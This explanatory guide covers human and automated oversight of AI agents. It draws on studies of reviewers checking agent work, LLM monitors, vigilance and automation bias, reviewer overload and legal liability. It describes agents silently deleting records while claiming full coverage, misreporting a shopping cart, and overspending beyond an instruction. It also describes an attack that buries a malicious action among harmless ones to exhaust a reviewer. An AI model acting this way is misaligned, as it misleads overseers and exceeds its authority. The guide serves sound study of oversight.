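Reading randomly chosen parts of the trace is a poor way to find a single bad step. An agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute makes 144,000 in five days, and a random sample of 100 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including the one call that deleted records. Searching the trace for delete commands would find it immediately. Random sampling is better for finding problems that recur. If a tenth of the calls have the same problem, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

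The owner can also ask how many records went into each stage of the work, how many came out, and what happened to the rest. This takes little technical knowledge, and software can produce the counts without relying on the agent.

### When the process looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, the researchers' web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

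In the first study, people ran three set tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent added only two items to a shopping cart but recorded three in its log. The participant read the log and believed it.

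The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written explanation linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the explanation and 15 of 23 with the specification. The study used different tasks for each format, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People also took longest with the specification.

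Many people who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a summary such as "find the ticket prices, add them up and compare them with the annual pass" can describe a run with a guessed price as accurately as one with the right price, because it leaves out the detail that was wrong.

Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right only from 70% to 71%. The reviewer learns much more from checking something that usually differs between right and wrong runs, such as whether the agent can point to the page with the children's price.

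A summary of the process also focuses the reviewer on the steps and sources the agent chose. One participant complained that people could check only the sources the agent had used, although other sources might disagree. A flowchart of the price agent's work might include a box labelled "clean data", which would give the owner no reason to look for missing sale prices.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

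| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The two additional correct judgments both came from people accepting right answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, which is a serious drawback because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

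Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. A tick in the agent's report is therefore one more claim for the owner of the garden firm to check.

### What studies of 12 people can support

The differences in the table are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure them with Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

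| Effect of the redesigned display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the results neither establish nor rule out a benefit. The time saving could also be zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The study had 24 wrong answers per display, but by the usual statistical standards it would have needed about 375 to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 54% from one of 64%.

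Small studies are more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for measuring how often people catch it. In all three studies, people missed errors even though they had the evidence to find them, and in the last two, some justified their judgment by saying the process was reasonable. These results give designers good reason to worry about process summaries, but they don't give an owner a detection rate to rely on.

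The rate in everyday use could well be lower. Participants in the last two studies knew their job was to judge the answer, and in the third many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in daily life. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and newer models may make different mistakes.

### Asking a model to find the silent choices

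An owner who doesn't know that the agent deleted records is unlikely to ask about them, so it would help to have a monitor list the agent's unasked choices. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on this. They mention dropping incomplete records as a choice that may be reasonable but still calls for the user's judgment. Their three tests contain 100 examples each, all from software development:

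- Omitted requirements: the researchers deleted about five requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor had to find the behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covered.
- Changed behaviour: they altered five behaviours in a program so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. For example, a grading program might accept answers with a similar meaning when the documentation requires an exact match.
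- Later objections: they took real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided, and cut the record off just before the objection. The monitor had to name the decision and cite the evidence for it.

The test with later objections comes closest to the owner's situation, because it uses real work and choices that real users would have wanted to know about.

Each model worked once with the original material and once with a version that ordinary software had organised. For a coding session, the software groups each request with the agent's actions and response, then collects the groups that belong to the same task. For program code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it. Every piece keeps a link to its source. In the garden firm's trace, this could put the request for current prices, the command that deleted 1,800 records and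 the claim of full coverage side by side.

The table gives the best score that any of the eight models achieved. All the measures run from 0 to 1.

| Test and measure | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements: finding them | 0.494 (Kimi K3) | 0.558 (Kimi K3) |
| Changed behaviour: describing the changes | 0.690 (Kimi K3) | 0.730 (Kimi K3) |
| Changed behaviour: locating the code | 0.560 (GLM-5.3) | 0.708 (GLM-5.3) |
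| Later objections: naming the decision | 0.513 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.518 (GLM-5.3) |
| Later objections: citing the evidence | 0.55 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) | 0.61 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) |

These scores aren't all percentages of problems found. The score for omitted requirements is an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the monitor's findings that are right, with recall R, the share of the omissions it finds:

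F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A monitor that found 56% of the omissions and was wrong in 44% of its findings would score 0.56. Partly correct findings count as half.

A monitor's score for describing changed behaviour is 1 if it fully describes all five changes in a program, 0.5 if it describes four, and 0 if it describes three or fewer. Because this scoring is strict, a score of 0.730 is better than it looks. The score for locating the code measures how much the lines the monitor points to overlap with the lines the researchers changed.

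A monitor earns 1 point for fully identifying the decision a user objected to and 0.5 for a partial match. A score of 0.518 means the monitor fully identified the decision in at most about 52 of the 100 sessions. The evidence score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one of the passages human reviewers had selected. A monitor with a low evidence score may sometimes have cited other passages that were just as good.

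Organising the material mainly helped models find where to look. In the later-objections test, it raised all eight models' evidence scores, but the best score for naming the decision barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra found the evidence more often but became slightly worse at naming the decision. A monitor could likewise point to the command that deleted the 1,800 records without recognising that those records were the competitors' special offers.

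Even with organised material, the best monitors cited none of the selected passages in 39 of 100 sessions. An agent may have made important choices even when the monitor's list is empty, and an owner who reviewed only the listed choices could easily accept a run containing a choice they would have rejected.

Real monitoring is also harder because a monitor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, whereas Sun and colleagues told the models that every session contained a decision to report and every altered program contained exactly five changes. However, they ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

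Longer records make the task harder. With the original sessions, the average evidence score across three models fell from 0.667 in the shortest third to 0.422 in the longest third. Organising the material raised the score for the longest third to 0.53. Those sessions had a median length of about 86,000 tokens, and a five-day run by four agents would probably produce far more. The garden firm may get better results if the monitor reviews one shop or one stage of the work at a time.

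Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the tests of a connection to an outside service passed because they reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported this only when the added review was switched on. Five chosen cases can't establish how reliable the review is, but this one shows why it matters what data a passed test used. If the price agent checked its prices against saved copies of the shops' pages, the prices would match even if every shop had since changed them. The gateway's log would show whether the agent had visited the live pages.

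## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

The owner's checks would expose the missing sale prices only if the owner is still alert enough to wonder why 18,000 product pages produced 16,200 prices. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they are tired, errors are rare, a machine has already suggested an answer, or they no longer do the work themselves. The formula for spacing reviews leaves this out because it uses a fixed detection rate. Most measurements of these effects come from other jobs, such as flying aircraft and reading X-rays, so nobody knows exactly how far they apply to overseeing agents.

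### Half an hour of attention

Laboratory research on sustained attention, reviewed in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), began in 1948, when the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had people watch for brief, occasional targets. They reliably detected fewer targets after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

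*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied such findings to people who supervise automated industrial plants. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

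Reviewers are worse at catching errors when they have other duties. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the software's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well, at least in 30-minute sessions. The garden firm's owner, who serves customers while the agent works, also has to monitor alongside other tasks.

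### Missing what is rarely there

Even alert experts miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six.

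The later readers knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first of these, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) didn't reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

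An owner who has just read 200 correct prices may see an odd one and assume there is a good reason. Improving the agent makes errors rarer, which can lower the share of them that the owner catches. The better agent is still safer overall. At Evans and colleagues' miss rates, a reader misses six errors when 50 of 100 cases contain one, and 0.3 on average when only one case does. But an owner who relies on a review to stop one rare, serious error should plan for the lower detection rate.

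### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
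|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

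*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations.

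People can follow wrong advice because they never check it, dismiss the evidence against it, or look at that evidence without taking it in (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). In earlier experiments cited in the paper, 21% to 75% of participants accepted an automated aid's wrong diagnosis of a fault in a simulated life-support system. Most of them hadn't fully checked the diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

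### Skills that fade without use

Operators usually take over from a machine because something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs the most skill. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost much of that skill. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never acquire the same skill.

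Manzey and colleagues measured a short-term version of this problem with 56 engineering students, who managed faults in the simulated life-support system. The students did better with automated help than without it. But those who had used the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed it, had trouble when they returned to manual work. The experiment was too short to show how much skill people would lose over several years.

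The garden firm's owner could lose their knowledge of the products. If the owner leaves the comparison of hedge trimmers to the agent, they may eventually be no better than the agent at noticing that two models differ.

### Can oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents combine all these problems, and they sum up the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can follow, and it asks for approval of steps while the person is also trying to get something done. Repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at gathering evidence and solving problems. When something unusual happens, they have neither an up-to-date picture of the run nor the skill to intervene.

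Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a model did well, and may train later models on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, this training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans without any developer intending it, which would make careful review even harder.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and the evidence for its claims varies:

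| Claim | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention declines | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Decades of laboratory experiments |
| People miss rare errors | The same testers approved most dangerous commands, but nobody compared this with a session where such commands were common | Radiologists, laboratory searches |
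| People defer to the machine | Users accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable | Radiologists, physicians, simulated fault repair |
| Skills fade | Developers describe feeling distant from the code they review | Trouble returning to manual work in a simulation |
| Training rewards weak oversight | A proposed mechanism | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them |

The evidence is strongest for problems that appear within a single session. The claim that overseeing agents causes lasting skill loss is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain activity during one task doesn't measure someone's ability to oversee an agent.

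One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which may mean they have learned where to look. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Both sides could be right, since a developer might supervise more selectively each month while slowly losing the knowledge needed to choose well what to check. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people on known errors over a long period.

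### Four thousand requests a day

Some limits are simple arithmetic. Suppose a company has one reviewer who can give six hours of attention a day and needs 33 seconds per decision, about the median time with Hossain and colleagues' combined-effect prompt. The reviewer can make

6 × 3,600 / 33 ≈ 650 decisions a day.

If the company runs 20 agents and each makes 200 requests, the reviewer faces 4,000 requests and can properly review 16% of them. Reviewing them all would take more than six reviewers. If one person reviewed them all, each request would get 5.4 seconds, a third of the time people spent on even the conventional prompt. Attention fades quickly, so six hours of reviewing is a generous assumption.

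The company's protection then depends on which requests the reviewer sees. If the reviewer picks 16% at random and approves 24% of the harmful ones among them, the review stops about 12% of all harmful requests. If a monitor ranks the requests so that the top 16% include four-fifths of the harmful ones, the same reviewer stops about 61% by checking those instead.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls reviewer overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. Many users respond by no longer reviewing at all. In the 290 incident reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 incidents, and in 80 of those the user had let actions run without approval. Approving each action often meant answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

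### A model in which asking more protects less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. Software gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, runs those below a threshold and sends the others to the reviewer. After ℓ requests, a reviewer with capacity C stops a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, where C is its capacity. Each further request lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance falls to 20% after 65 requests in total.

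Turan then varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions would get through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer gets every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, so sending any single action for review is always safer than letting it run. But each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer may need to catch a dangerous one later.

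An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In a version with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the software sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

No people took part, and the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although a real one could take a break. Turan labelled about two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. A company therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many requests to send reviewers, but the model shows how more requests could reduce protection.

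### Fewer requests, breaks and work by hand

Software can settle the easy cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and software correctly clears 900 harmless ones. The reviewer then reads only 100 requests, of which 10% are harmful instead of 1%. There is little direct evidence that this makes people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18, but the whole task took about two minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone.

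Breaks have better support. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, either by moving reviewers between tasks or by sharing a long run among several people. However, each handover takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

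Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. The garden firm's owner could do the same by matching ten products without the agent each week. Bainbridge based this advice on what was known about skill and memory rather than on a trial, but matching ten products takes only a few minutes. Practice matters more as the agent improves, because a reviewer who rarely has to intervene gets almost none from the job itself.

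Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Before opening the final report, the owner might write down that several competitors are running promotions. The owner would then look for sale prices in the database and notice they were missing. Manzey and colleagues give indirect support for this, since only a minority of people who had checked all the necessary information followed the wrong diagnosis. But this may be because careful people both check more and make better decisions.

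A second opinion can sometimes direct a reviewer's attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians diagnostic advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both cues together, the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light was based on other models' ratings, unlike the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, which were based on the agent's own account.

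### Testing reviewers with planted errors

When a reviewer finds nothing wrong, the agent may be working well, or the reviewer may have stopped noticing errors. To tell the difference, someone can plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches.

Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are rare. When a screener spots a planted item, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

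Planted errors may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. When they added displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Practice at spotting wrong prices may therefore do little to help reviewers spot missing records.

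Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Planted errors are therefore more dependable for measuring how often reviewers miss errors than for reducing those misses.

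The garden firm could run such a test as follows:

1. An employee chooses ordinary errors, such as an old price with a new date, a members' price recorded as the regular one, a hedge trimmer matched to the wrong version, or a deleted record.
2. The employee puts them into a copy of the database, keeps a private list, and makes sure that nobody uses the copy for real decisions.
3. The owner knows that tests happen but not when, and reviews the copy as usual.
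4. After each test, the employee reveals the error and records whether the owner caught it.

If the test is an approval request, the harness must block the planted action whatever the owner decides. The owner also needs to know which errors were planted. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Feedback on the planted errors is better than feedback on every decision, since Caruso and colleagues found that constant feedback makes people even more reluctant to report rare targets.

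The planted errors should also stay rare. If the employee puts 20 into a single review, the owner will soon expect them and probably catch more than usual. If every second review contains one planted error, a five-day run with a dozen reviews contains six, so collecting 20 results takes more than three runs.

Suppose the owner catches 14 of the 20. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval only to about 60% to 78%. A small drop in the next test may be due to chance, since a reviewer with a constant detection rate of 70% would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 about 23% of the time.

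Even this rough estimate helps with planning. In the earlier example of a $40 review, the best interval between reviews is 5.0 hours if the detection rate is 48% and 7.7 hours if it is 85%. The owner can choose an interval between the two and refine it as more results come in.

The total can hide a serious weakness in catching one kind of error. The owner might have caught nine of ten wrong prices but only five of ten missing records. An automatic count of records would then help more than another hour of reading. If the owner starts missing errors of every kind, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They also warn that an employer could misuse the scores to judge staff, and that reviewers may then learn to find the planted errors instead of the real ones.

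## Who must oversee the agent and who answers for it

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewer catches, but someone still has to answer for the ones the reviewer misses. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that the agent can't, because existing US law doesn't hold software legally responsible for what it does with a wallet. The loss has to fall on a person or a company, and there are usually several candidates.

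### A $480 subscription

Suppose the garden firm's owner gets tired of making every payment by hand and gives the agent a company card with a $1,000 limit. An employee running the agent tells it to buy one price list for at most $150. The list turns out to be a year old, so the agent decides a subscription to live prices would serve the goal better. The harness shows the employee the prompt "Continue to checkout?" without a price. The employee clicks yes, and the agent buys a year's subscription for $480.

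| Party | What could have prevented the purchase | Records it holds | When it might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | A payment prompt that always shows the price and the user's limit | Tests of how often the agent exceeds instructions | If the product was faulty or the contract promised more |
| Deployer (the firm) | A card with a $150 limit | The trace, the card settings and the employee's instruction | By default, because its card paid |
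| User (the employee) | Asking for the price before clicking yes | Little beyond what the harness kept | Rarely, though the firm may blame them |
| Payment provider | Refusing a payment above a limit the customer had set | Amount, payee, time and type of authentication | If the law treats the payment as unauthorised |
| Publisher | A cancellation period | The order and the terms the agent accepted | If the firm can undo the contract |

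The firm could have prevented the purchase most easily, since lowering a card limit takes a few minutes. The developer could have prevented similar purchases for all its customers at once. The employee could have helped only by noticing that the prompt left out the price.

No single party holds all the records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers at an industry conference discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. In this case, the card company sees a valid card and a charge below the card's limit, and the publisher sees a customer who accepted its terms. Only the firm can show that the agent's limit was $150, and it loses its best evidence if the harness didn't keep the employee's instruction. A signed mandate would have shown the card company and the publisher that limit before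 the sale.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, separates authority to spend from authority to judge. The card gave the agent authority to spend, but nobody had authorised it to decide that a subscription was a fair substitute for a list.

### Does the firm owe the publisher?

In most of the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law adopted by 49 states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the act's definition of an "electronic agent" covers programs that start an action or respond to one without a person's review, and today's purchasing agents could fit it. The Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*) lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A lack of human review therefore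 doesn't free the firm from the subscription.

The firm's better argument is that the agent exceeded its authority. But when a human employee does this, courts often ask what the other side could reasonably believe, and the publisher had no way of knowing about the $150. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a growing debate about how agency law, which governs such cases, applies to software that makes purchases.

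The model law also lets individuals undo the effect of an error if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct it, and a company can't remove this right by contract. The garden firm may not have this right, because it belongs to individuals. The publisher could also argue that its checkout page offered a chance to correct the order, although only the agent saw that page.

### Was the payment unauthorised?

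Whether the card company must refund the money is a separate matter. Under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst explains. In the UK, payment providers generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments. But another law firm, Pinsent Masons, points out that a user who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't approved any particular payment, so it is unclear which of the agent's payments would be unauthorised.

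Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons expects attention to focus on three parts of the UK's 2017 regulations: how a payer gives consent, the payer's duty to follow the provider's terms, and who is liable for unauthorised payments. These rules can conflict. If the card's terms forbid customers from sharing its details with software, the firm may have weakened its claim to a refund even though it never agreed to pay $480. The employee's click weakens the claim further.

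The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes a lack of guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's fraud rules, which in most cases require a consumer's payment provider to reimburse them if a criminal tricks them into sending money. Similar rules could help a customer whose agent obeyed instructions a criminal had planted on a web page. They would do little for the garden firm, because the publisher delivered what the agent ordered.

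UK payment rules may change. The government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) ran from 14 July to 6 October. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Consumer law is more settled. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March that consumer law covers transactions by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. However, a firm buying for its business usually isn't a consumer.

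In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised bank transfers. It generally doesn't protect consumers who gave their card or code to the person who made the transfer, unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. How this applies to software is unsettled. The rule doesn't cover business accounts, so the garden firm's owner should plan for the firm to bear any loss up to the card's $1,000 limit.

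### Blaming the software

Under California law, the owner of an agent that allegedly harms an outsider cannot argue in defence that the software acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The law firm Baker Botts says the law applies from 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

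Suppose the three subagents' combined requests take a small shop's site offline for a day, and the shop sues in California. Under AB 316, the garden firm can't defend itself by saying that the agents chose their own pace. But the law doesn't by itself make the firm liable. The shop still has to prove its case, and the firm can dispute what caused the outage, argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or show that others share the fault.

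This firm would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, because the owner's table of permissions gives "a small shop's site slows down" as the worst likely outcome of reading the shop's pages. The table also shows that the owner planned a gateway to count the requests. Writing down a risk therefore helps or hurts a firm depending on whether it acted on the risk.

AB 316 would also apply if the firm sued the developer over the subscription. The developer couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could point to the $1,000 card and to the employee who clicked yes.

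### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act describes in detail what a human overseer must be able to do, but these requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply only to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of these: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

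The price agent belongs to neither group. It probably would belong to one if the owner reused it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a firm that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the developer's duties.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
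- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is hard to meet for an agent with subagents and rented machines, because stopping the model alone leaves the machines running. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard, as the trial with physicians trained to use AI showed.

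Article 14 sets no maximum workload, minimum time per decision or required detection rate. Its one exact number concerns remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that such frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

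The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. The requirements for authority and support are useful to a reviewer, because a company that gives one person 4,000 requests a day would struggle to show that it had provided either.

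None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date of any advice on these duties matters because it may use the old deadline. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes the duties as having applied since August 2026.

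### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May and June. The framework is written specifically for AI agents and applies in any field. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

IMDA divides the work inside an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams set protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems. In one IMDA case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore names an owner who stays accountable for the use of a report-writing system, while the experts who use its drafts must check and approve them.

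In a small firm, the owner does nearly all of these jobs, so the division of duties with outside suppliers matters more. IMDA recommends that contracts specify obligations on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier can't provide features such as logs of tool calls, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

IMDA also recommends requiring a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments and messages, and when an agent does something unusual. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

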